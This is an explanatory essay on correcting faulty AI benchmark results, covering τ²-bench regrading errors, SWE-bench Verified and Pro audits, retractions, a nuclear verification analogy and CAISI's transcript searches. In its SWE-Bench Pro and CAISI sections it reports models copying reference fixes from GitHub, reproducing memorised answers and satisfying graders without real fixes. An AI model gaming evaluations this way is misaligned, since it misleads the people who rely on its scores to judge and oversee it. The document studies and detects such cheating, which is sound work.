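The other part of the audit concerns τ²-bench, a related test in which the simulated customer may also have tools. It has its own leaderboard and comes with a command that re-grades old logs with new code. Liu tried the command on public files with several versions of the code.

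In release 1.0.1 the maintainers fixed the grading of the banking tasks. They warned that scores from before and after the release were not comparable, and published both sets. They also said that the fixes would raise scores, except for one corrected reference value that might turn a pass into a failure. Liu's re-grade found no such failure. The correction still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. These changes matter to anyone who chose a model by rank, even though nothing went wrong with the correction.

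An earlier release, 1.0.0, had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the changes but included no warning that they affected comparisons. On four older files, the new criteria flipped 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

Re-grading gave some of the telecom files invalid scores. The re-grading command identifies "solo" mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with another name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. It printed a warning for each failed call but still reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the solo agent with the expected name kept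 its recorded score, which suggests that the name check was the cause.

An evaluator who had overwritten the old telecom scores would have replaced sound figures with absurd ones. If the old score is still visible, a fall of 82 points is an obvious reason to investigate. Liu proposes that the command should stop when too many replayed calls fail, and that evaluators should publish a task-by-task list of the verdicts that a re-grade changes. Evaluators can produce that list only if they have kept the old verdicts.

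This is a good argument for keeping old scores, but not for continuing to use them. The banking correction was sound, and customers comparing banking agents should use the corrected scores. τ²-bench's maintainers now keep results from versions 1 and 2 under separate tabs with a warning not to compare them, so the old results stay available but are not ranked against the new ones.

### Notices beside unchanged numbers

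HAL's maintainers learned of the three errors on 3 September 2026. They reproduced all three on their own archive, added notices dated 5 October and replied to Liu on 7 October. This was a quick response, especially since the group had archived the leaderboard's code in July.

The notice about costs says that HAL counted some responses twice and that costs are overstated by different amounts in different rows. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound and says they are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. Another notice tells log users to remove the reference actions and warns that these are sometimes in the middle of a record.

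On 3 November the old costs, scores and logs were still in place, and the maintainers had not yet recalculated the costs. By then nobody responsible for τ-bench or τ²-bench had answered Liu's reports about their code. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom fault, but the maintainers had not adopted it.

The notice about the Generalist's scores is adequate, because it stops readers from drawing the false conclusion. Readers of the notice about costs know that some figures are double the true cost, but they can't tell whether $149.98 means $149.98 or $74.99. HAL could keep every old cost and add a column of corrected costs next to it. The logs contain the data needed to do this for nearly every run that Liu examined.

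HAL has done something like this with faulty tasks. On its *Benchmark* page for the original airline test, it warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and directs readers to a version with the other 26. The old results are still available to people who need them.

### Rules for old records

Few evaluators have written down what they will do with a faulty result, but Batzner and colleagues have done so for their shared collection. Nobody may edit an accepted record, because that would undermine any analysis that refers to it. To correct a small mistake, such as a typo in an identifier, someone adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If a record was submitted in error or rests on faulty source data, the maintainers mark it as retracted with a brief reason but do not delete it.

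When two results both follow a valid method, the maintainers keep both. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another, and the collection records each score with the harness that produced it. If people dispute a record on other grounds, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite a new run.

These rules are still largely a proposal. When Batzner and colleagues described them, nobody had yet disputed a contribution. HAL's costs would be a difficult first case if the collection contains doubled figures. The error is too large to count as a typo, and faulty source data is a ground for retraction. But retracting a whole record over its cost would also cast doubt on the accuracy figures it contains. It would be better to add a record with the corrected cost and the same accuracy, so the rule for corrections should cover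 more than minor mistakes.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, report a small practical trial of similar rules. Mizan is an Iraqi benchmark that tests language models on standard Arabic, Iraqi Arabic and knowledge of Iraqi civic life. Each published run is a dated snapshot of one model version, one set of questions and one version of the harness. Its makers retract a run if the measurement failed, while a sound run is superseded when a newer one exists.

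The team has used both rules. Charts of the first results showed two runs with scores near zero on one half of the test, although at least one of the models did well on the other half. This looked like a technical failure, so the team publicly retracted both runs and tested the models again. It then improved the harness and repeated the evaluation of all 27 systems. The new runs superseded the old ones, which stayed on record.

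Because the team kept the results of the first round, it could compare them with the second. A model's overall score moved by 0.5 points on average and by about 1.2 at most, which is evidence that the test is stable.

Mizan was an easy case, though. One team produced and corrected all the results within a single study, so it had no outside party to persuade. A score near zero is also easy to notice. The Generalist's 0.30 looked like an ordinary result, and a rule to retract only damaged runs can't help until someone realises a run is damaged.

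Rules like these also depend on version labels that change whenever the result could change. *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) gives an example from outside AI, a set of records that track changes to clinical-trial registrations. Its makers twice found defects and each time issued a new set instead of editing the published files. One defect was in how their software read a list of deletions, and fixing it required no change to the written definitions. If they had derived the version label from the definitions alone, the corrected records could have had the same label as the faulty ones. Similarly, Liu traced all the movement in τ²-bench's banking scores to the grading code and none to the tasks, so a label that covered only the tasks would have stayed the same.

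### Whether the wrong number keeps circulating

Critics of this approach can object that a notice leaves a wrong number in circulation and that most people will never read the notice. Experience in science supports them. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when biomedical articles referred to a paper after its retraction, only 5.4% of the passages containing those references mentioned the retraction. A retraction is a much stronger signal than a note above a table. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* notes that researchers continue to use datasets that their makers have withdrawn, even in peer-reviewed papers.

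However, replacing the number does little in these cases. Someone who copied a HAL cost into a paper in July still has the old figure, and only a direct message is likely to reach them. Replacement helps people who visit the leaderboard after the correction, but HAL could help them just as much by showing the corrected cost in the table and linking to the old one. The objection is therefore a good reason to move a wrong number out of the most prominent place, but not to delete it. If the evaluator can't calculate a better figure, a prominent notice may be the most it can offer.

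A warning that human visitors can read may not reach software. The converters that fill Batzner and colleagues' collection copy figures from leaderboards automatically, and they will not copy a warning in a nearby paragraph unless someone has written code to fetch it. Liu proposes adding a machine-readable errata file to the dataset, which would list the known errors, the records they affect and how to correct them. For HAL, the file might contain entries like these:

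| Error | Affected records | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs counted twice | Runs whose logs contain nested entries for the same response | Count each response once |
| Missing grades | Episodes that ended without triggering the grader | Treat the verdict as missing, or use the re-graded one |
| Grader's actions in the log | Episodes in which the grader replayed the reference solution | Keep only actions that match the agent's own tool calls |

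People who downloaded the dataset from then on would get the errata with it, and their software could apply the corrections automatically. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) makes a similar proposal for European laws, internet standards and scientific papers. The datasets it measured contained original texts with known errors but lacked the official corrections. It suggests giving each document a metadata field that points to the correction, so that dataset builders can replace or flag the faulty text. Larger models chose the corrected version when their prompt included such a label, but the study did not measure whether a label in the training data has the same effect.

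HAL had not changed its archives by 3 November, so its errata were still only on web pages. Adding an errata file to the archives would not correct copies that people had already downloaded, and software could ignore the file. The file could also contain mistakes. Liu's rule from September would have listed 73 graded episodes as ungraded, and anyone who had applied it would have needed the later correction. An errata file therefore needs its own date and version number, and its maintainers should keep the earlier versions.

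## Retract the result or stop recommending the test

A notice beside an old score doesn't help readers much if they learn only that about 30% of the test's tasks are faulty and that some faults raise scores while others lower them.

Retraction makes most sense in that situation. A partly corrected score may be no closer to the truth than the original, but it looks more reliable because someone has checked it. Some faults also make it impossible to recompute the score. If a model saw the answers during training, an evaluator can't tell from the logs what it would have scored otherwise. It is then more honest to tell people to stop relying on the score than to give them a new one.

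The effect of a retraction depends on what is retracted. An evaluator can retract a result and keep using the test, as Mizan's makers did with two failed runs. The maintainers of a test can retract the test itself, which casts doubt on every score obtained with it. Anyone who has recommended a test can withdraw that recommendation without retracting the test or its scores. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding tests but did not retract any scores.

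### SWE-bench Verified, February 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that developers have already fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). The model passes if its patch satisfies tests it isn't shown. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

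By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% were flawed: 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description left out, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails.

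The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gives 59.4% as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. That figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were ones that o3 struggled with. The audit found flaws in 82 of them, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The audit did not cover the other 362.

An audit of the tasks a model fails will mostly find tests that are too strict, so someone also has to check the passes to find tests that are too weak. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that did this for the top 30 submissions to Verified. Its stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Verified therefore has some tests that are too strict and others that are too weak, and these faults affect some submissions more than others.

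OpenAI's other complaint was that models had been exposed to the answers. It first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and the possibility that it dated from around version 4.1 of the software.

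OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the reference fix, a separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identifier.

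This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores, but a later score gives some idea. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's page that tracks scores on several coding tests, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% on Verified, as reported by the model's developer. If the run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Either the model knew things that the task descriptions left out, or many of those tasks were fairer than OpenAI thought.

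OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. OpenAI warned that Pro was not perfect, but when it questioned models about Pro's tasks, it found less evidence that they had seen the tasks before, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built SWE-Bench Pro from longer tasks in several programming languages. The best pass rate on its public set of 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this test too.

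OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and some model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five software engineers looked at each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the two results.

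| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail because they differ from the original fix in some detail | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that a model could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass because the tests check only part of the feature | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | A model that follows the instructions fails the tests | Too low |

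The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults there.

On 8 July OpenAI wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro". The recommendation had lasted 135 days. This time OpenAI named no replacement and said it hoped others would build new tests.

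### What a score of 80.3% could mean

Suppose that 30% of the tasks are broken and nobody knows which way each fault works. Let R be the reported pass rate, B the share of tasks that are broken, and x the share of all tasks that are both broken and counted as passes. Sound tasks make up only 1 − B of the test, so any passes beyond that number must be on broken tasks. This gives

R + B − 1 ≤ x ≤ B.

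For R = 80.3% and B = 30%, x is at least 10.3%, so at least 75 of the 731 tasks were broken ones that the model passed.

If someone repairs every broken task, the new pass rate will be between 50.3% and 100%. It is lowest, at R − B, if the model had passed all the broken tasks and solves none of them after the repair. It is highest if every failure was on a broken task and the model now solves every repaired task.

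| Share of tasks broken | Broken and counted as passes, at least | Pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agent-assisted review) | 7.7% | 52.9% to 100% |
| 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 10.3% | 50.3% to 100% |
| 34.1% (engineers' review) | 14.4% | 46.2% to 100% |

These ranges are too pessimistic because they treat every result on a broken task as worthless. A model that passes an overly strict test has probably written a correct patch. If only low-coverage tests let bad patches through, false passes can't exceed the engineers' figure of 9.4%, and the pass rate after repair would be at least 70.9%.

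The calculation also assumes that the pass rate and the audit cover the same tasks, that every task outside the broken 30% is sound, and that the model would get the same results on sound tasks if it tried again. OpenAI gives both figures for the 731-task public set, so the assumption about coverage seems safe. It is less safe to assume that a pass on a sound task is genuine. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 15.6% of the public set. A model can copy the answer to a sound task as easily as to a broken one, so the true pass rate could be below 50.3%.

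Even with a range this wide, broken tasks alone can't explain the rise in scores over those eight months. If 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with a 23.3% pass rate solved at most a third of the sound ones, and a model with 80.3% solved at least 72% of them. Copying and changes in how people ran the test might each account for some of the rise. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the test's official leaderboard, gives GPT-5 23.3% in its description of the early results and 41.8% in its current table, and the limits on cost and number of turns varied between runs.

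### Scale AI's repair and an outside audit

Scale AI in effect responded by repairing the test. According to Morph, Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September, eleven weeks after OpenAI's retraction. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and the model developer Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the test.

That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running a project's entire test suite. Fifteen other edits did not fix any defect. But in 141 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked something the instructions did not state, which was one of OpenAI's main complaints. In one task, the tests required the application name "Sample", while the instructions could reasonably be read to mean "Sample.app". No model had solved this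 task before the repair, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it once the instructions covered the point.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. After one engineer revised a task's instructions, a second who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it, and the team accepted the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team didn't rewrite tests to match the instructions, and it almost always removed tasks whose tests were too weak.

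GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5% on V2. Morph lists it at 64.6% on the original, again using the developer's figure. If 30% of the original tasks were broken, repairing them could have raised that score to 94.6% at most. For repairs to explain the rise, the model must have wrongly failed nearly every broken task. The two runs also differed in other ways. V2 has fewer tasks, and it prevents models from looking up the fixes but not from remembering them. Even so, a rise of 31 points suggests that the faults mostly made scores too low.

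An earlier audit by Datacurve, which makes a rival test called DeepSWE, reached a similar conclusion. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge the patches. The audit found that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The 24% can't be right for every model, because a model that wrote only correct patches would then score 76%, and one model had already scored 80.3%. Because the audit covered only 30 tasks and relied on an AI judge, it is better evidence that the tests made both kinds of error than of how common those errors were.

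V2 and Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath both weaken the case for abandoning a faulty test. The retraction was a reasonable warning while no repaired version existed, but it is not a reason to avoid a sound one now.

Whether to recommend V2 depends on what people want it for. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, so the test can show almost no further progress by the strongest models. Dan and colleagues' subset of 51 hard tasks does not separate the top four systems either. V2 is more useful to a customer comparing smaller or cheaper models, whose scores range from 87.2% to 97.5%.

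### The auditor's own interest

OpenAI audits tests on which its own models compete. In February The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better, so OpenAI might gain from abandoning one. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that the July retraction came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline of Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accused the company of a double standard for rejecting the test just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI.

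In Morph's list, GPT-5.6 Sol trails Grok 4.5 by 0.1 points, which is less than one task, and Claude Fable 5 by more than 15 points. So OpenAI did have a reason to want the test dropped, but Grok's lead was a minor part of that reason.

The findings can be true despite the motive, and the best evidence for them comes from Scale AI, which has the opposite interest. Scale AI advertised for a *Senior AI Product Manager* to turn the credibility of its coding benchmarks into revenue, yet its team changed or removed far more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. Artificial Analysis had also dropped Pro from its rankings in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit came out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes that decision to models copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

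The bigger risk is that a developer chooses which tests to audit. It has more reason to look for faults in tests where its models trail than in tests where they lead. Even if every audit it published were accurate, the remaining tests would still favour its models.

### What a retraction costs and what it leaves in place

Abandoning a test interrupts the record of past progress. Morph counts 116 models with Verified scores, and a new test starts with no scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that Epoch has continued to run the test, using 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure. This continues a series of comparable scores but doesn't address the problem of models that have seen the answers.

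In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be easy to compute for Pro, since it takes only the stored verdicts and a list of the broken tasks. From the totals alone, we can tell only that the model that scored 80.3% passed between 72% and 100% of the sound tasks. Rescoring the old results seems better than discarding them, provided that people treat copying as a separate problem.

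The replacement may also turn out to be faulty. Pro was itself a replacement, and OpenAI recommended it for less than five months. Artificial Analysis has changed tests again since it dropped Pro. Version 1.5 of its index for coding agents used DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (*Methodik des Coding Agent Index*), but version 2.1 no longer includes DeepSWE (*Coding Agent Index Methodology*). *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately corrupted solutions through the official graders of several newer tests. On 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the grader accepted a solution that a separate review had found defective.

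People who follow a recommendation bear some of this burden. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro as developers were making the same change. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the organisation hid the version history from agents, blocked GitHub and checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's scores for three GPT-5.4 models to within four points. These precautions were sensible, but CAIS used the same tasks and tests as OpenAI, so comparing scores could not have exposed faults in those tasks and tests.

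OpenAI could stop recommending Pro, but withdrawing the test was up to Scale AI. On 22 October, Scale's leaderboard still showed the original scores and didn't mention OpenAI's audit or V2. Developers also kept reporting results. Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, appears in Morph's list at 89.9% on the original test. It failed only 10.1% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it passed broken tasks that make up at least 19.9% of the test. Some developers may have stopped reporting results, since neither Scale's leaderboard nor Morph's list has a Pro score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

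People who submit a score can withdraw it without waiting for the test's owner to act. Morph reports that in September someone who had submitted a result of 570 out of 731 asked Scale AI not to publish it. The submitter explained that they had written seven of the patches after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 entries contained traces of later public code or tests. Because the request concerned only that result and gave specific reasons, it cast no doubt on anyone else's score.

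## Who can establish the error when several parties share the result

Someone who submitted a score can withdraw it, and the owner of a leaderboard can correct what it publishes. A result that several parties produced together or formally adopted is harder to change, because each party has vouched for it and may have acted on it. If one party finds a fault, the others have to decide whether to accept the finding, often without seeing the evidence.

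### One party, all parties or a neutral body

The case for letting any party declare the result wrong is that a measurement can be wrong even if some parties don't admit it. Acting alone is also fast, and outsiders often notice a fault first. For example, Liu reported three errors to HAL's maintainers, who confirmed all of them.

A party may look for faults only in results that hurt it, which can skew the comparison. Suppose two developers' models each correctly solve 70 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails each model on ten of them, a different ten for each. Both score 60, so the tie is correct. If one developer proves its ten errors and the evaluator corrects only those, its model takes a false lead of 70 to 60, even though each correction was accurate. OpenAI's audit of Scale AI's test raised a similar worry.

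Requiring every party's agreement makes it harder to correct a result selectively, since a rival can refuse until the evaluator has checked the failures of the rival's model too. It also respects the original agreement, because a government that endorsed a joint figure did not promise to accept whatever figure a partner might later prefer. But unanimity gives every party a veto, including one whose model benefits from the error. It can also delay a correction even if everyone acts in good faith. If nine parties each had a 90% chance of replying by a deadline, independently of one another, all nine would reply in time only 39% of the time, and the known error would stay in use until they did.

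A neutral body has no model in the ranking, and rivals may show it evidence they would not show each other. But it is slower and costs more, and it can still make the same measurement error if it runs the same harness as the parties.

Much of the conflict disappears if any party can warn others about an error but cannot change the result alone. Any party should be free to publish a challenge and stop relying on the result, and nobody should be able to block a notice that it is in dispute. Changing the result should require confirmation from at least one party that does not gain from the change. The parties then need a neutral body only if they still disagree after seeing the same evidence, or if they cannot show the evidence to each other.

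### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

AI has little history of such disputes, but arms control has a well-documented one. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and in 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of them were a "likely violation".

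The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why the estimates were too high. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The rock under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so it transmits them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore had a larger seismic magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. The US had derived its formula from American and French tests, so the formula overestimated Soviet yields unless analysts corrected for the difference.

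The general formula was

M = A + B log Y + bias,

where M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield, and the bias depends on the test site. The US government kept its constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave a version for large explosions in Nevada. With a bias of b for the Soviet site, it becomes

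log Y = 1.25(M − b) − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had magnitudes of about 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives these yields:

| Bias | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 175 kilotons |

Each tenth of a unit of bias lowers the estimate by a quarter. Evernden and Marsh estimated the combined yield of all Soviet underground tests at 59 megatons without a correction and 19 megatons with the values they considered right.

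Studies in the early 1970s disproved American analysts' assumption that explosions in granite followed one line everywhere. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government rejected this finding until 1977 and then chose a bias of 0.2, although the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. Evernden had helped discover the bias and was defending his own work, but the Office of Technology Assessment confirms that scientific panels repeatedly called for a larger correction and that the government raised it several times.

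Surface waves also provided evidence that did not depend on the bias, because they largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), by Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University, used these waves to calibrate the P-wave estimates. The seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical estimated yields, close to 150 kilotons.

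People also suspected cheating because the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect, as if the Soviet Union had first obeyed it and then stopped. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its other site, Novaya Zemlya.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. By the same method, about as many American tests had estimates above the limit. Measurement error alone would produce such results, because if a country always tested at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests would appear too large. Applying the method to both countries showed that these estimates were weak evidence of cheating.

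### What the Joint Verification Experiment added

Analysts could reduce random error by combining methods. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But combining methods does not remove an error in the correction for the site. To correct that error, both governments needed an explosion in Kazakhstan whose yield they could measure in another way.

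The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and did so in 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Soviet explosion took place on 14 September. They planned to record each explosion with seismometers and also measure its yield on site. The American on-site method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed and short-circuited the cable, and the wave's speed indicated the yield.

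If M comes from seismometers and Y from the cable, the bias is the only unknown in the formula. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and P waves alone gave yields in Nevada to within a factor of 1.45. If their errors are independent, one explosion determines the bias to within about 0.16. That is enough to distinguish a bias of 0.2 from one of 0.45, but not 0.35 from 0.45.

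A calibration explosion also tests the rest of the calculation. Sykes and colleagues used a bias of 0.35 and got an average of about 153 kilotons for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. Evernden and Marsh's formula would give well over 200 kilotons with the same bias, so the two teams must have used different magnitudes or different curves. They could have agreed on the bias and still disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

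One explosion could not establish the correction for the whole Soviet site, because the correction varied within it. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with Soviet yield estimates and found that the relation between P-wave magnitude and yield differed between the site's north-eastern and south-western parts.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case of rivals working together on verification. The experiment suggests that a measurement both sides can make themselves is more persuasive than a formula that one side keeps revising in private. But the comparison with AI fails in important ways. Yield is a physical quantity, and the governments had a second way to measure it. Nobody has an equivalent of the cable for an AI model's skill at hacking or biology, so a second test may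 disagree with the first because it measures something else. Developers also replace models within months, whereas rock stays the same for decades.

Outsiders also had better access to the evidence. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for 96 explosions at the Soviet site from a worldwide network of stations. Nobody can observe from another country how a confidential model is tested, but an AI evaluator can store every attempt and examine it again years later.

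### CAISI's search of its own records

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, used its stored attempts in this way. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, describe how it searched its old transcripts for invalid passes, in which a model had found the answer instead of working it out or had satisfied the grader without doing the task. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes.

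CAISI used AI models to search the transcripts. At first it set them to flag too many cases, because a person can discard a false alarm but will never see a case that the search missed. It then refined the instructions, gave the models the intended solutions, and combined several models' judgements. People checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

| Test | Share of attempts with an invalid pass, at least |
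|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, answer found | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, grader satisfied without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures because the search may have missed cases. They also don't show how the models differed. On the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks it used, CAISI found five invalid passes by o4-mini, two by o3 and none by the other three models. Removing the invalid passes would lower o4-mini's score by one point and leave the scores of the three models with none unchanged.

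An evaluator that searches its own results for errors is harder to accuse of attacking only the results it dislikes, and CAISI has no model of its own in the comparison. But outsiders cannot fully check CAISI's highest figure, because its version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks.

CAISI also discovered a difference in method by reading other evaluators' transcripts. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while others ran it without. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and has clarified the rules it gives models. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper on transcript searches with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other evaluators. The joint paper includes case studies using a shared open-source tool. The tool should make searches easier to repeat, but evaluators who use it with the same instructions may miss the same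 cases.

### What proof the others can ask for

A party that challenges a shared result can offer five kinds of proof. Private tasks and confidential models limit each of them differently.

| Proof | What it can show | If the tasks are private | If the model is confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reproduction: the smallest case that triggers the fault | The fault exists | An invented task may have to replace the real one | A scripted answer can usually replace the model |
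| Access to stored attempts | How many results the fault affected | Transcripts can reveal the tasks and answers | Transcripts can reveal how the developer's system works |
| Known-answer test: grading answers whose correctness is already known | Whether the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | The owner may have to run it while others watch | No effect, since the test doesn't need the model |
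| Independent recomputation | Whether the corrected score is right | The reviewer needs access to the tasks, or can check only the arithmetic | Stored attempts may be enough, but new runs need access |
| Check on models the challenger does not own | Whether the correction treats all models alike | The owner may have to run it | Other developers must supply the model or its attempts |

A minimal reproduction, such as running an agent that only says goodbye through Chen's harness, shows that the fault can occur, which should be enough to justify a warning. Anyone who wants to replace the joint figure should also show how often the fault occurred and let another party recompute the score with its own code. Checking the other models matters most when the challenger has a model in the ranking, because it shows whether the fault lowered only that model's score.

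CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or a representative subset if they want to keep some tasks private. If they can share neither, they can still disclose their settings and how they reviewed the transcripts. A subset works well for common faults. If a fault affects 5% of attempts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, the sample would need about 1,000 attempts to have the same chance. The other parties should have a say in how the evaluator draws the sample, since an evaluator choosing alone can leave out embarrassing transcripts.

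Confidential models also make it hard to prove which model the evaluator tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The hardware could also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The paper warns that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and that even if the hardware works, the science of evaluation is too immature for many important properties to be verified.

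Some evidence is too dangerous for the parties to share with each other. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint work on tests of chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge could leak sensitive security information. A neutral body with the right clearances could examine the evidence and publish only its finding, but the other parties would have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence.

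### The International Network's joint test

The closest AI example of a result shared by governments is a test by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The test was meant more to improve methods for testing agents than to rank models, and the paper does not name the models.

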